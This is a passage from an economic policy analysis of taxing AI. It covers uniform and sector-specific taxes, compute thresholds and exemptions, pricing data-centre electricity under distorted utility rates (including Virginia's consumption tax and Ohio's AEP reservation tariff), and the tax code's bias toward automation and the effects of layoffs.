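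Even so, a single rate can sometimes fully correct the harms in this model, because firms decide only when to switch. At any moment, the tax needs to be right only for the sector about to switch. A government can therefore charge every sector the same rate and change it over time to suit each one as it nears its switch. This works only if the sectors switch in the right order. A uniform tax delays every sector, but those where the firms themselves have least to lose still switch first.

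Acemoglu and Lensman prove that a uniform tax can reach the best outcome only if the sectors that are most dangerous to society are also the most dangerous to the firms in them. Social media may not meet this condition, since disinformation could be disastrous for democracy and still profitable for the platforms.

Suppose that in a disaster, AI in hospitals would do damage of 3, of which lawsuits would make the hospitals bear 2.5, while AI in social media would do damage of 5, of which the platforms would bear 1. Hospitals should switch to AI first because it would do less damage there, but under any uniform tax the platforms switch first because they would bear less of the damage they cause. A tax high enough to keep the platforms from switching for thirty years would delay hospitals even longer.

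A temporary ban can change the order in which sectors adopt the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman consider a "regulatory sandbox" that bars sectors with damages above some threshold from using the technology until a set date and leaves the rest unrestricted. If firms in every sector bear less than the full damage, at least one combination of threshold and date is better than no restrictions. The government has to know which sectors are the most dangerous, but it doesn't need an exact tax for each. The proof doesn't show that any particular ban is good, and a ban that lasts too long can do more harm than good. Acemoglu and Lensman also find that a ban combined with a uniform tax works better than either alone, because the ban corrects the order and the tax slows adoption in the unrestricted sectors.

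A tax on chips is cruder than the uniform tax in this model because sectors use different amounts of compute for each dollar of output. A disinformation campaign might need very little compute. As its authors point out, the model is limited by its assumptions that a disaster is no more likely to come early if more sectors adopt the technology, that nobody learns to use the technology safely by adopting it, and that society is risk-neutral. The model also covers only where firms use AI, so it offers little guidance on AI systems that are dangerous before anyone outside the developer has used them.

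### Exemptions and training thresholds

A government that cannot vary the rate may still be able to vary what it taxes. In the three-use example, the value of an exemption depends heavily on who gets it.

| What the tax covers | Best single rate | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| All three uses | zero | none |
| Frontier training and safety research | zero | none |
| Frontier training and other uses | $2 | $4 |
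| Frontier training only | $4 | $8 |

Exempting the whole harmless group, including weather forecasters, achieves nothing by itself, because the harm from taxing safety research still cancels out the benefit of taxing training. Exempting safety research achieves half of the possible gain.

This exemption is also the harder one to police, because a developer knows much better than a tax inspector what a run was for, and a lot of work serves both purposes. Suppose that half of the training that disappears from tax returns has been relabelled as safety research, and that companies spend money on relabelling as long as it costs less than the tax it saves. The leakage formula from the two-service example then applies, with L at 0.5 and the same $4 of damage from declared and relabelled training. The best tax on declared training falls from $4 to $2, and the gain falls from $8 to $2. A $4 tax would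 produce no gain.

Albrecht expects any definition of taxable compute to fail, because companies will relabel their work to escape a narrow one, and a broad one will cover everything with a processor. He asks whether the tax should apply to a chip that renders a video game, a laptop running code, or the same code running in a data centre. He also expects medicine, climate research and national security to ask for exemptions, and lobbyists to campaign for each one.

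The exemptions in the Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff paper are easier to administer because they depend on size, ownership and age. The tax would leave out internet infrastructure, small corporate IT departments that serve a firm's own workforce, and small local operators that don't sell to hyperscalers. All but the largest companies would also get relief for equipment they installed before 2024. If a fifth of a data centre's assets were that old, its tax would fall by a fifth.

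These tests are somewhat related to harm from AI, since frontier training takes place in large, new data centres. But the same companies rent out chips for weather models and safety research, and a chip from 2023 does as much harm per operation as a new one. The staff chose the exemptions to put the burden on the companies most able to pay, a reasonable aim for a tax meant to raise revenue.

A threshold on training compute targets the danger more closely than a flat rate does. The EU's AI Act already uses one, presuming that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. *Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy* proposes taxing larger training runs at higher rates, to discourage the largest ones while leaving people free to use smaller, safer models. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* would set a hard cap on the total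 compute that a company uses for research and development, tax compute below that cap progressively, and cap single training runs separately.

The second proposal also covers safety research, unless the government exempts it. In the three-use example, a flat tax that covers safety research produces no gain.

A rising rate also gives companies a reason to split their runs. If the tax goes up with the square of a run's size, a company owes 100 for one run of ten units but only 50 for two runs of five. The tax is meant to encourage companies to train two weaker models instead of one stronger one, but a company could also split the training of a single model across two runs, so tax inspectors would have to treat linked runs as one.

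The tax's threshold has to move over time, and there are good reasons to move it in either direction. Gordon and Patel observe that the base of a tax on training compute shrinks as training becomes more efficient. An equally dangerous model then takes less compute each year, so a threshold meant to catch every such model has to fall. But a commenter on *Data taxation*, a proposal to slow AI progress by taxing training data, argues that the first company to train a model at a new level of ability adds a lot of risk, while those that follow with similar models add somewhat less. With carbon emissions, by contrast, a thousand motorists do a thousand times the harm of one. A tax aimed at the first model to reach each new level needs a threshold that rises with the frontier. One threshold can't do both, so a government would have to decide whether it is more worried about the newest models or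 the spread of older ones.

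## Pricing data-centre electricity when power rates are already distorted

The harm from supplying a data centre with power doesn't depend on what the chips are doing, unlike the harm from AI systems themselves. Meters already record how much electricity the centre uses, and economists have long estimated the damage from power stations. Pricing the harm is still difficult because regulators control the price of electricity, which rarely equals the cost of supplying one more kilowatt-hour.

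### Emissions, local costs and stranded investment

Emissions are the easiest of these harms to price. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) uses a figure of 0.81 pounds of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour for American electricity. If a metric ton of carbon dioxide does $50 of damage, each kilowatt-hour does about 1.8 cents of damage. The paper cites estimates that a chatbot query uses up to 0.34 watt-hours, so a million queries do up to about $6 of climate damage. The total is large only because the industry uses so much electricity. The International Energy Agency expects data centres' electricity use to grow by 15 per cent a year, to nearly 1,000 terawatt-hours (a terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours) by 2030.

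Other harms are local. A new data centre may need a substation or a larger water main, and if the utility spreads the expense over all its customers, the neighbours pay part of it. Faivre and Cen also cite accounts of low water pressure interrupting supplies near data centres. A carbon price addresses neither problem. Ramzanali's *34 Ways to Tax AI* (2026) sensibly lists an electricity tax, an emissions tax and a water fee as separate options.

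Stranded investment is money a utility spends on capacity that data centres then don't use. The harm depends on how much capacity a developer reserves, and it is greatest when a developer reserves a lot and uses none.

Higher electricity bills are not always a harm in this sense. PJM is the power market that covers 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, D.C. Its wholesale power cost $114.50 per megawatt-hour in the first half of 2026, up from $76.16 a year earlier, according to MyChesCo's *PJM Power Costs Jump 50% as Data Centers Drive Capacity Surge*. PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, attributes $10.48 of the cost to existing and forecast data centres (Utility Dive, 2026). That figure covers only the capacity market, which pays generators to be available. The monitor also says that data centres did not cause all of the rise in capacity costs (Monitoring Analytics,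 2026).

When data centres bid up the price of existing power stations' capacity, households lose and the power stations' owners gain the same amount. The two cancel under the wedge rule, so the price rise alone does not justify a corrective tax, although a government that cares more about households than about the owners may still want to act. The cost of a substation that nobody uses does not cancel in this way, because no one gains from it.

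Forecast demand can raise electricity costs before data centres are built. PJM's December auction cost $16.4 billion, of which about $6.2 billion related to data centres not yet built, Utility Dive reports. If they never open, some of that money will have kept unneeded power plants running. ITIF's *Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them* (2026) blames market design for higher bills, because bills do not rise everywhere data centres are built and some regions pay generators based on forecasts.

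National Taxpayers Union's *Data Centers* cites an analysis in which power cost an average of 14.46 cents per kilowatt-hour in the ten states with the most data centres in 2025, and 14.39 cents in the rest. This is weak evidence, because it doesn't show what prices would have been without the data centres, and cheap power may attract them. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a new data centre always raises its neighbours' bills, since a customer that pays more than its power costs to supply helps pay for the wires everyone uses.

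### The best tax on a marked-up price

Utilities have large fixed costs, and regulators usually let them recover much of these through the price per kilowatt-hour. That pushes the price above private marginal cost, which is what the utility spends to supply one more kilowatt-hour. The price also leaves out the damage from pollution, which distorts it in the opposite direction. A legislature that wants to tax data centres usually has to take the resulting rate as given.

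Let p be the rate, c the private marginal cost and d the external damage. A tax of t makes the wedge p + t − c − d, and setting this to zero gives

t* = d − (p − c)

The best tax per kilowatt-hour is the damage it does minus the amount by which the customer's rate already exceeds the cost of supply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a kilowatt-hour costs 5 cents to supply and does 3 cents of damage, so its full cost to society is 8 cents. At a rate of 7 cents, customers overpay by 2 cents, and the best tax is 1 cent. At a rate of 10 cents, they overpay by 5 cents, which is more than the damage, so any tax would push the price further above the full cost.

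The table assumes that each extra cent on the price cuts use by 100 million kilowatt-hours. The loss from a wrong price then grows with the square of the error.

| Rate, cents | Best tax, cents | Loss with no tax | Loss with the textbook 3-cent tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | $8.0 million | $0.5 million |
| 5 | 3 | $4.5 million | none |
| 6 | 2 | $2.0 million | $0.5 million |
| 7 | 1 | $0.5 million | $2.0 million |
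| 8 | zero | none | $4.5 million |
| 10 | rebate of 2 | $2.0 million | $12.5 million |

At 7 cents, the textbook tax is worse than no tax because it moves the price from 1 cent too low to 2 cents too high. The top row is for customers who pay less than it costs to supply them, perhaps because the utility has charged part of their connection to someone else. Their tax should be higher than the textbook tax.

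### How far American rates are from social cost

Borenstein and Bushnell (2021), in *Do Two Electricity Pricing Wrongs Make a Right?*, measured p, c and d for homes across the 48 contiguous states from 2014 to 2016. They removed fixed monthly charges from bills to find the price a household paid for one more kilowatt-hour (p). They calculated private marginal cost (c) by adding the cost of power lost in local wires to hourly wholesale prices. They estimated damage (d) from how power-station emissions changed with day-to-day changes in demand, valuing carbon dioxide at $50 a ton.

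The average American household paid 11.5 cents for electricity with a social marginal cost of 9.9 cents, made up of 3.7 cents for supply and 6.2 cents in damage. With these averages, the formula gives a best tax of 6.2 − (11.5 − 3.7), or about −1.6 cents, because the average household was already paying slightly more than the social marginal cost.

Rates varied widely around the average. About 39 per cent of residential sales were at rates below social marginal cost. A tenth of sales were priced at least 2.8 cents below it, and another tenth at least 6.7 cents above it. Rates were furthest above social marginal cost in California and parts of New England. They were furthest below it in parts of the Dakotas, Nebraska and Minnesota, and were also below it in much of the Midwest and South. California's power was fairly expensive to produce but caused little damage. Power in the upper Midwest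 was cheap to produce but caused a great deal of damage, largely because of coal.

Borenstein and Bushnell also calculated that, with both the markup and the pollution damage, wrong prices wasted an average of half a cent per kilowatt-hour. With only the markup, the waste would have been 2.3 cents, and with only the damage, 2.7 cents. A textbook tax on top of existing rates would correct for the damage but leave the full markup, so it would have raised the waste for the average household from about half a cent to about 2.3 cents per kilowatt-hour.

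These figures need adjusting for data centres. Borenstein and Bushnell did not study commercial or industrial rates, which rely more on hourly pricing and peak-demand charges. Large customers also often take power at high voltage and make little use of the local wires that household markups help pay for. A data centre's markup is therefore probably smaller than a household's, and the best tax on its electricity is probably higher.

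Supply costs have also risen. Wholesale power in the Great Lakes region, which overlaps with PJM, averaged about 3.5 cents per kilowatt-hour in their data. Based on the market monitor's breakdown, energy alone cost about 7.3 cents in PJM in the first half of 2026. Inflation explains only part of the difference. Where rates have risen less than supply costs, the markup has shrunk and the case for a tax is stronger.

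### Virginia taxes use

The Virginia General Assembly's *Data center Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026) charges data-centre operators 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour consumed from July 2026 through June 2028. The rate is the same at every hour and for every source of power, including electricity operators generate themselves.

The tax gives operators a reason to use less electricity, which cuts emissions and some of the strain on the grid. But an operator that switches from a gas turbine to a solar farm saves nothing in tax. The tax doesn't cover water and may even increase its use, because operators can cool servers with less electricity by evaporating more water. It also doesn't address stranded investment, since a developer that reserves 200 megawatts and never opens pays no tax.

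Taxing self-supplied power is sensible, since operators could otherwise avoid the tax by installing their own generators, but the best rate is different from the one for grid power. An operator that runs its own gas turbine pays no utility markup, so in the invented example its best tax is the full 3 cents, compared with 1 cent for a customer on a 7-cent grid rate. A single rate for both gives operators too much reason to leave the grid, and those that leave stop contributing to its fixed costs.

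The law also caps the state's revenue at $600 million a year and refunds any excess to operators in proportion to the tax they paid. At 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, the state reaches the cap when data centres use about 54.5 terawatt-hours. Beyond that point, the industry's total tax stays at $600 million, but an operator that uses more electricity still pays more because its share of the total rises. The average tax after refunds falls as the industry's use grows, and would be 0.75 cents at 80 terawatt-hours. At that level, a small operator would pay about 0.75 cents for one more kilowatt-hour, while an operator with a quarter of the state's total use would pay about 0.56 cents.

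Lawmakers don't seem to have based the tax on any estimate of damage. Senate Democrats wanted more revenue from data centres, according to E&E News' *Virginia Dems clinch deal to tax data centers*. Bloomberg Law's *Virginia Senate Floats Data Center Fee to End Budget Impasse* (2026) reports that an earlier Senate plan would have charged data centres $35 to $45 per kilowatt of diesel generator, depending on capacity and emission standards, and raised $582 million in fiscal 2027. Unlike the final tax, that fee distinguished dirty generators from cleaner ones. Lawmakers also kept a sales-tax exemption that Bloomberg Law reports was worth nearly $2 billion in fiscal 2025, more than three times the most that the new tax can raise in a year.

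### Ohio charges for reservations

Ohio's measure is a tariff, a schedule of rates that a utility must charge, and it applies to reserved capacity. The state regulator, PUCO (2025), ordered AEP Ohio to adopt it and said that it protects other customers from the cost of underused investments made for data centres. AEP Ohio's *Data Center Tariff* covers new data centres, and expansions, of more than 25 megawatts. Contracts run for up to four years while a site builds up its electricity use, and then for eight more.

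Each month the utility bills a large data centre for at least 85 per cent of its contracted capacity, even if it uses less. A centre that contracts for 200 megawatts and uses 80 pays the demand charge on 170. Under the previous minimum of 65 per cent, which the law firm Vorys describes, it would have paid it on 130. The minimum is lower for smaller sites. It is 72.5 per cent for a 50-megawatt contract and reaches 85 per cent at about 117 megawatts.

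Most of the other terms make it hard for a developer to leave the contract early. It must provide security worth half of its minimum charges over the whole contract, unless it has a strong credit rating and plenty of cash. It can't leave until five years after the build-up period, and then only by paying another three years of minimum charges.

This charge comes close to a corrective price on stranded investment. A developer that reserves capacity it may not need now pays for most of what the utility builds for it. The charge is inexact because it leaves up to 15 per cent of the capacity uncovered, and because substations and lines usually last much longer than twelve years.

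The tariff does not reduce emissions and may slightly increase them. The operator with a 200-megawatt contract could raise its use from 80 to 170 megawatts and pay only for the extra energy, because its demand charge would stay the same. Faivre and Cen draw the same distinction for taxes, between a charge on electricity use, which encourages using less, and a charge on reserved capacity, which encourages predictable demand. A state that wants to address both harms needs both charges.

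Demand for connections fell sharply after the tariff took effect. AEP Ohio told the regulator in February 2026 that developers had signed contracts for 5,642 megawatts, out of more than 30,000 they had proposed, according to New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts ‘right-sized load’ as data center pipeline shrinks further*. The utility takes this as proof that the tariff removed speculative projects. The tariff probably removed many, but the figures don't separate projects that were never going to happen from real ones that went to another state.

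The Ohio Manufacturers' Association has challenged the tariff in the Ohio Supreme Court. According to Marietta Times' *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working* (2026), the association argues that AEP should not single out one industry and never proved that 30,000 megawatts of demand was coming. The later drop in that number suggests that the forecast was inflated, as the manufacturers said, but it also supports the tariff, because a charge on reservations should discourage inflated forecasts. The objection to singling out one industry is harder to answer, because a steelworks that reserved 200 megawatts and used 80 would leave just as much equipment unused as a data centre that did the same.

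The Buckeye Institute's *Undermining Ohio's Competitive Edge* (2026) objects that the tariff penalises large, flexible customers. A data centre that can cut its use on the hottest afternoons may spare the utility from building capacity for peak demand, but its minimum bill is the same whenever it runs. The Ohio Consumers' Counsel's *Data Centers in Ohio* (2026), however, says that an alternative proposed by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta would have put more of the cost on households.

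The tariff also leaves out most generation costs. PJM's capacity market sets those costs for the whole region, so other utilities' forecasts can still raise Ohio bills. PUCO has since acted separately to keep the cost of supplying data centres out of the default rate, which customers pay if they haven't chosen a supplier.

### Carbon taxes and tradable permits

Neither state's measure distinguishes coal power from wind power. Jiang (2026), in *Revisiting the Missed Pigouvian Opportunity of the First Industrial Revolution*, proposes a uniform carbon-based tax on AI, arguing that carbon is among AI's most easily measured harms. Bornstein and Bedi say an earlier proposal to tax data centres 5.2 cents per kilowatt-hour would penalise those that run on clean power.

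The *Clean Cloud Act* (2025), a bill from U.S. Senators Sheldon Whitehouse and John Fetterman, would charge for emissions above a baseline. The fee would start at $20 a ton and rise each year by $10 plus inflation, according to a summary from the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee. At the average emissions rate of American electricity, $20 a ton is about three-quarters of a cent per kilowatt-hour, and the baseline would reduce that. Utilities would pay the fee on grid power and could recover it only from the data centres and other facilities the bill covers.

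A carbon tax that applies only to data centres can fail to cut emissions. An operator can reduce its tax by signing a contract for the output of an existing wind farm, but if the farm's former customers then buy coal power instead, total emissions stay the same. A carbon price on every power station avoids this problem and also changes which stations run. Borenstein and Bushnell think that change is probably quite valuable. They doubt only whether households in places with high electricity rates should pay the carbon cost in addition to those rates.

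A government can keep the incentive for power stations to cut emissions without raising the price of power much. Under a cap-and-trade system, it issues a fixed number of tradable permits to emit, and it can give power stations free permits in proportion to the electricity they generate. A coal station still has to buy more permits than a gas station, but the average cost of power rises little. Where the electricity rate already exceeds social cost, it is an advantage that such schemes hide the cost of carbon from consumers, though economists have criticised them for it.

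Bornstein and Bedi want a permit system for AI itself that would reduce the computation used to run models and let universities and small companies profit from being efficient. Permits fix the quantity of harm but leave its price uncertain, the reverse of a tax. Marked-up electricity rates are a problem for permits too, because a permit that adds 3 cents to the cost of a kilowatt-hour discourages its use as much as a 3-cent tax does. The regulator would therefore have to issue more permits where power is already overpriced. Unlike a carbon permit, a permit for computation also costs the same whether the chips run on coal or wind power.

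If a binding carbon cap already covers the power stations, a further carbon tax on data centres has no effect on total emissions. The data centres use less power, so the power stations need fewer permits, and other companies buy and use the spare permits. Leakage, L, is therefore 1. An AI permit scheme inside the cap also has no effect on total emissions, for the same reason.

The best electricity tax is also lower where carbon emissions are capped. Suppose carbon accounts for 2 of the 3 cents of damage in the invented example. Under the cap, one more kilowatt-hour adds no carbon overall, so it does only 1 cent of damage. Permits raise the supply cost and the rate by the same amount, so the 2-cent markup at the 7-cent rate doesn't change. The best policy therefore changes from a 1-cent tax to a 1-cent rebate. When Borenstein and Bushnell wrote, the only American carbon caps on electricity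 were in California and a group of northeastern states, where household rates were already well above social cost.

A tax on data centres can reduce emissions even under an emissions cap. If the cap has a minimum permit price, the tax can lower demand enough to leave permits unsold. The government can also cancel the permits that the tax frees. If the capped region imports power from outside, some of a data centre's emissions fall outside the cap, and the tax should still cover them.

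## Taxing AI when wages are already taxed more than machines

In the electricity case, the best tax was lower than the textbook one for customers who already overpaid for power. The US tax code distorts prices in the other direction. Taxes take between a quarter and a third of what employers spend on typical workers, but almost nothing from the return on a server, so a firm can save money by automating work that a person could do at lower cost to society. A government that cannot rewrite the tax code may be able to offset some of this bias by taxing AI. Whether it should do so depends mostly on what happens to the people who lose their jobs.

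### What the tax code takes from workers and machines

When an American worker in the 12 per cent income-tax bracket earns another $100, her employer pays $7.65 in payroll tax, and she pays $7.65 in payroll tax and $12 in income tax. The employer spends $107.65 and she keeps $80.35, so taxes equal about 25 per cent of the employer's cost. In the 22 per cent bracket, they equal about 35 per cent. State income taxes raise these figures. Social Security benefits offset part of the tax, because higher contributions can earn a higher pension.

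Economists measure the tax on machines with the marginal effective tax rate, the share of an investment's return that goes in tax over the investment's life. The Congressional Research Service's *CRS Model Estimates of Marginal Effective Tax Rates on Investment* (2025) puts the rate at 3.3 per cent for corporate equipment and 1.8 per cent for software.

These rates are so low because a 2025 law permanently lets firms deduct the whole cost of most equipment and software at once. Suppose a company buys a server for $1,000. At the 21 per cent corporate tax rate, the deduction saves it $210, so it puts up only 79 per cent of the price. It later pays 21 per cent tax on what the server earns and keeps 79 per cent, so its rate of return is the same as it would be with no corporate tax. If it borrows the money, it can deduct the interest too, and the tax becomes a subsidy of 21 per cent for equipment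 and 23 per cent for software. Just before the law, when firms could deduct only 40 per cent at once, the rates were 10.8 per cent for equipment and 20.2 per cent for prepackaged software, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* (2025).

The US tax code has long taxed labour more than machines. In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020) estimated that the tax rate on labour was between 25.5 and 33.5 per cent. They put the rate on equipment and software at about 20 per cent in 2000, 10 per cent in the 2010s and 5 per cent after the 2017 tax reform. More generous depreciation deductions explained about half of that fall.

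A firm that replaces a worker with an API subscription deducts the fee as it would have deducted the worker's wages. Because the firm doesn't buy a machine, it benefits from the low tax on machines only if the AI company passes on the savings. Part of the fee pays the AI company's engineers, whose wages are taxed like anyone else's, so an AI service that takes a lot of human work to produce has a smaller tax advantage.

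### A machine that costs more than the worker it replaces

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a worker takes home $100 and costs the firm $125 including tax. Her time is worth $100 to her, so her labour costs society $100. A machine that does the same job costs society $115, and a 5 per cent tax brings the firm's cost to $120.75. The firm saves $4.25 by buying the machine. The treasury loses $25 of labour tax and collects $5.75 on the machine, so it is $19.25 worse off. The worker is no better or worse off, because she loses $100 of pay but gets back time she values at $100. In total, society loses $15.

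A total machine tax above about 8.7 per cent reverses the firm's choice, because $115 plus 8.7 per cent is $125. But at that rate, firms considering other machines still buy any that cost society less than $115, including some that cost society more than the worker does. Firms always choose correctly only when the machine tax is 25 per cent, the same rate as for labour. Above 25 per cent, they turn down some machines that are cheaper for society than workers.

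The real gap is probably wider than in this example. In the 12 per cent bracket, tax makes a worker cost 34 per cent more than their take-home pay, rather than the example's 25 per cent. The 3.3 per cent tax on equipment applies only to the machine's return. If a machine has to earn 8 per cent a year and loses 20 per cent of its value a year, the tax adds only about 1 per cent to the yearly cost of using it.

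The example assumes that take-home pay measures what the worker's labour costs society. This is true if, without the job, she would spend the time on something untaxed that she values at $100, such as looking after her children. But if she would find another taxed job at the same pay, her new employer would also spend $125 on her and presumably get at least $125 of work. Keeping her in the old job would then cost society at least $125, so the firm would be right to buy the $115 machine.

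The best machine tax therefore depends on how much of the lost work reappears in other taxed jobs.

| Share of lost work that reappears in taxed jobs | What the worker's labour costs society | Best total tax on the machine |
|---|---|---|
| None | $100 | 25% |
| 25% | $106.25 | 17.6% |
| 60% | $115 | 8.7% |
| 80% | $120 | 4.2% |
| All | $125 | zero |

Tax Foundation's *Increasing the Tax Burden on Automation Hurts Workers* objects that Acemoglu and his co-authors leave out the productive work supermarket cashiers can do once self-checkout machines free them. The table shows that if four-fifths of the displaced work reappears elsewhere, even the existing 5 per cent tax is slightly too high.

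The case for the tax is also stronger when people want to work at the going wage but can't find a job, perhaps because firms pay extra to keep staff motivated. If the worker's time without the job is worth only $80 to her and she finds no other work, the best machine tax rises to 56 per cent. Acemoglu and colleagues include a gap like this between the wage and the value of a worker's time, and it is the main reason they find that labour should be taxed at a lower rate than capital.

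They also cite a study by Garrett, Ohrn and Suárez Serrato that compared US counties with more and less to gain from fast write-offs. In the counties with more to gain, investment rose 3.3 per cent more and employment 2 per cent more. On average, the machines that firms bought because of the tax break seem to have come with jobs. Some of those jobs may have moved from other counties, and the machines were not AI systems. Still, the result should make policymakers hesitate before assuming that every subsidised machine displaces someone.

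### Which tax to change

If a government could change all its taxes, Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that it should tax labour at about 18 per cent and capital at about 27 per cent. They estimate that, compared with the tax system of the 2010s, firms would automate 4.1 per cent fewer tasks and employment would rise by 4 per cent. The welfare gain would be worth only 0.38 per cent of consumption, because people who take the new jobs give up time they also value. With these rates, there would be no reason to tax automation separately, which is consistent with the rule against taxing inputs.

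They find that if taxes on labour and capital are fixed, the best policy is a 10.15 per cent tax on automation, which raises employment by 1.14 per cent. Firms then automate a task only if this cuts the task's cost by more than 10.15 per cent. The tax forgoes little in cost savings, because it only stops firms from automating tasks where a machine is slightly cheaper than a worker.

A general tax on machines also discourages firms from buying equipment that no worker could replace, such as hospital scanners. So if the government can also adjust capital taxes but still can't cut labour taxes, the best combination is to tax automation at 12.9 per cent and lower the capital tax from 10 to 8.4 per cent.

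An automation tax is hard to collect because tax inspectors have to know which machines take over human tasks. An accountant's language model might replace a junior colleague, or it might let both of them take on more clients. South Korea avoided part of this problem by using an existing tax credit for investment in automation. Faivre and Cen cite research suggesting that the policy may be a cost-effective way to create jobs.

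Ending fast write-offs would be simpler. Brookings' *Does the U.S. Tax Code Favor Automation?*, a summary of the same research, focuses on this remedy. But ending them may do too little. The Congressional Research Service estimates that the 2025 law made capital 2.9 per cent cheaper to use than it would have been in 2027, when immediate write-offs were due to end. Even if write-offs account for the whole difference, ending them would raise the machine's cost in the example from $120.75 to about $124.36, and the firm would still buy it. Software costs would probably rise by more than this average, but scanners and tractors would also become more expensive.

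Cutting payroll tax reduces the distortion at its source. In the example, the firm keeps the worker once the labour tax falls from 25 per cent to below 20.75 per cent. The cut also encourages people to work in jobs that no machine threatens. The drawback is lost revenue. Ramzanali notes that about three-quarters of federal tax revenue comes from labour, so cutting all labour taxes by the same proportion would reduce federal tax revenue by about an eighth, before counting any gain from higher employment.

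Albrecht's argument that workers pay for capital taxes through lower wages also appears in ITIF's *How MIT's "Work of the Future" Project Gets It Wrong* (2020) and in Michel's *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas* (2026). The county study supports it only partly, because cheaper machines came with more jobs but no change in wages.

### Lost jobs and lost customers

Losing a job can ruin someone's life without being an externality in the economist's sense. If AI cuts the price of a translation from $50 to $30, translators lose $20 on each one and their clients gain $20. A corrective tax needs a loss that is not someone else's gain, and under the wedge rule these two cancel, as they did for households and power-station owners in the PJM market.

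When a translator stops working, the treasury loses the tax on their wages. Another loss arises when displaced workers can't borrow to get through retraining. Martin Beraja and Nathan Zorzi have shown that firms then automate too much, because they ignore this hardship.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) argue in *The AI Layoff Trap* that layoffs also create an externality between firms. Workers are customers, so a firm that lays people off reduces its rivals' sales. The firm gets all of the saving from a layoff but bears only part of the lost demand.

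One of their examples has seven identical firms. The wage is set at $100, and AI does a worker's task for $30, which saves the firm $70. A laid-off worker recovers 30 per cent of her lost income elsewhere. She would have spent half of the $70 she doesn't recover on the industry's products, so the industry loses $35 of sales. The firm that laid her off loses $5 of this, and its six rivals lose the other $30. Each successive task is harder to automate, so the firms eventually stop. They automate 65 per cent of tasks, although 35 per cent would give them the highest joint profit. Automation still raises their profits, but by only about a quarter as much as it could.

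The corrective tax is the part of the loss that falls on rivals:

τ* = λ × (1 − η) × w × (1 − 1/N)

Here w is the wage, η is the share of lost income that displaced workers recover, λ is the share of income that workers spend on the industry's products, and N is the number of firms. In the example the tax is $30 per automated task. The tax would be zero for a monopolist, because it bears the whole loss, and approaches $35 as N grows.

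In this model, a universal basic income leaves automation unchanged because a firm's customers receive it whether or not the firm automates one more task. A tax on profits doesn't change automation either, since it takes the same share of profit whatever the firm decides. Agreements between firms break down because each firm does better by automating, whatever the others do. If displaced workers end up earning more than before, η is above 1 and the automation tax becomes a subsidy. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas consider this unlikely, because workers in past waves of layoffs suffered large and lasting losses of earnings.

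The difficulty is that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas count lost sales as a loss to society. In their basic model, firms produce and sell the same amount however many people they lay off, so weaker demand only lowers the price. Customers gain what the sellers lose, just as the translators' clients did. They measure welfare by adding up profits and workers' incomes in money, which leaves out the benefit of lower prices. They acknowledge this omission in an extension where AI increases output, but the basic model has it too. A fall in joint profits therefore doesn't show that society has automated too much.

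The lost demand would be a true externality if prices didn't fall, so that goods went unsold and people who wanted to work stayed idle, as in a recession. Even then, a central bank could cut interest rates, or the government could spend more, without discouraging useful automation. The tax would be the right remedy only if those tools failed.

How owners use their profits also affects how much firms automate. In the basic model, owners spend none of their profits on the industry's products. If they spent half, the seven firms would automate 61 per cent of tasks instead of 65, so the result still holds. But owners spend or invest the rest somewhere, and the firms that receive the money gain sales. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say that a model with several industries would make the problem worse, because laid-off workers spend less on everything, but that follows only if owners' spending and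 investment don't make up the difference.

Their theory predicts that profits can fall amid mass layoffs, above all in industries with many small competitors, whereas economists would normally expect a technology that cuts costs to raise profits. The authors say that layoffs have not yet been large or fast enough to test this, and they present the result as a weakness in the economy rather than a crisis already under way.

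### A tax rate that follows wages

All these arguments for a tax assume that AI replaces workers on balance. It may instead make them more useful, so that firms hire more of them. In that case, the correct policy would be to subsidise AI, because the labour tax already keeps employment too low.

Choi and Connell, in *AI Deceleration (or Acceleration) by Taxation*, extend a leading macroeconomic model of automation to cover both AI that mostly substitutes for labour and AI that mostly complements it. They find that a tax designed for the first case causes large welfare losses in the second, and that the opposite mistake also reduces welfare. They note that most current proposals, from bans on data centres to fast write-offs for AI hardware, rest on one assumption or the other.

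An invented example shows why a wrong guess does so much harm. Suppose each unit of AI use does $10 of harm through lost employment if AI replaces workers, and $10 of good if it complements them. Suppose also that each dollar of tax reduces use by a million units.

| Policy | If AI replaces workers | If AI complements workers |
|---|---|---|
| $10 tax | gain of $50 million | loss of $150 million |
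| $10 subsidy | loss of $150 million | gain of $50 million |
| Neither | none | none |

A tax on AI that prevents $100 million of harm and costs users $50 million produces a net gain of $50 million. When AI complements workers, the same tax still costs users $50 million but also destroys $100 million of benefits to others. The net loss is $150 million, three times the gain in the first case.

Choi and Connell propose a rule that taxes automation when real wages fall and subsidises it when they rise. It is the only policy they compare that produces gains in both cases. They argue that people who want to slow AI down and people who want to speed it up should both be willing to commit to the rule in advance.

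Choi and Connell's test is strict because it requires a tax to produce gains in both worlds. In the example, a policymaker who thought there was a 75 per cent chance that AI replaces workers could set a fixed tax of $5 and gain $12.5 million on average. She would lose $62.5 million if AI did not replace workers, so the fixed tax fails the test, but it may still be worth having if an adjustable one is impossible.

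They would put the rule into practice in two steps. The government would first equalise taxes on capital and labour, then introduce a national sales tax on the use of AI, with a rate that could be negative. An independent labour-market body would tie the rate to unemployment caused by AI or to changes in real wages. But if the first step succeeded, the tax gap would no longer justify the second, and the sales tax would need another purpose, such as correcting for people who want work and can't find it.

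Other models also support a tax rate that changes over time. In *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), a tax that holds the wages of replaceable workers at their starting level leaves nobody worse off, but the necessary rate changes as AI improves and can rise throughout the transition. A tax that instead responded to changes in wages would end as soon as wages stopped falling, even if they stayed low.

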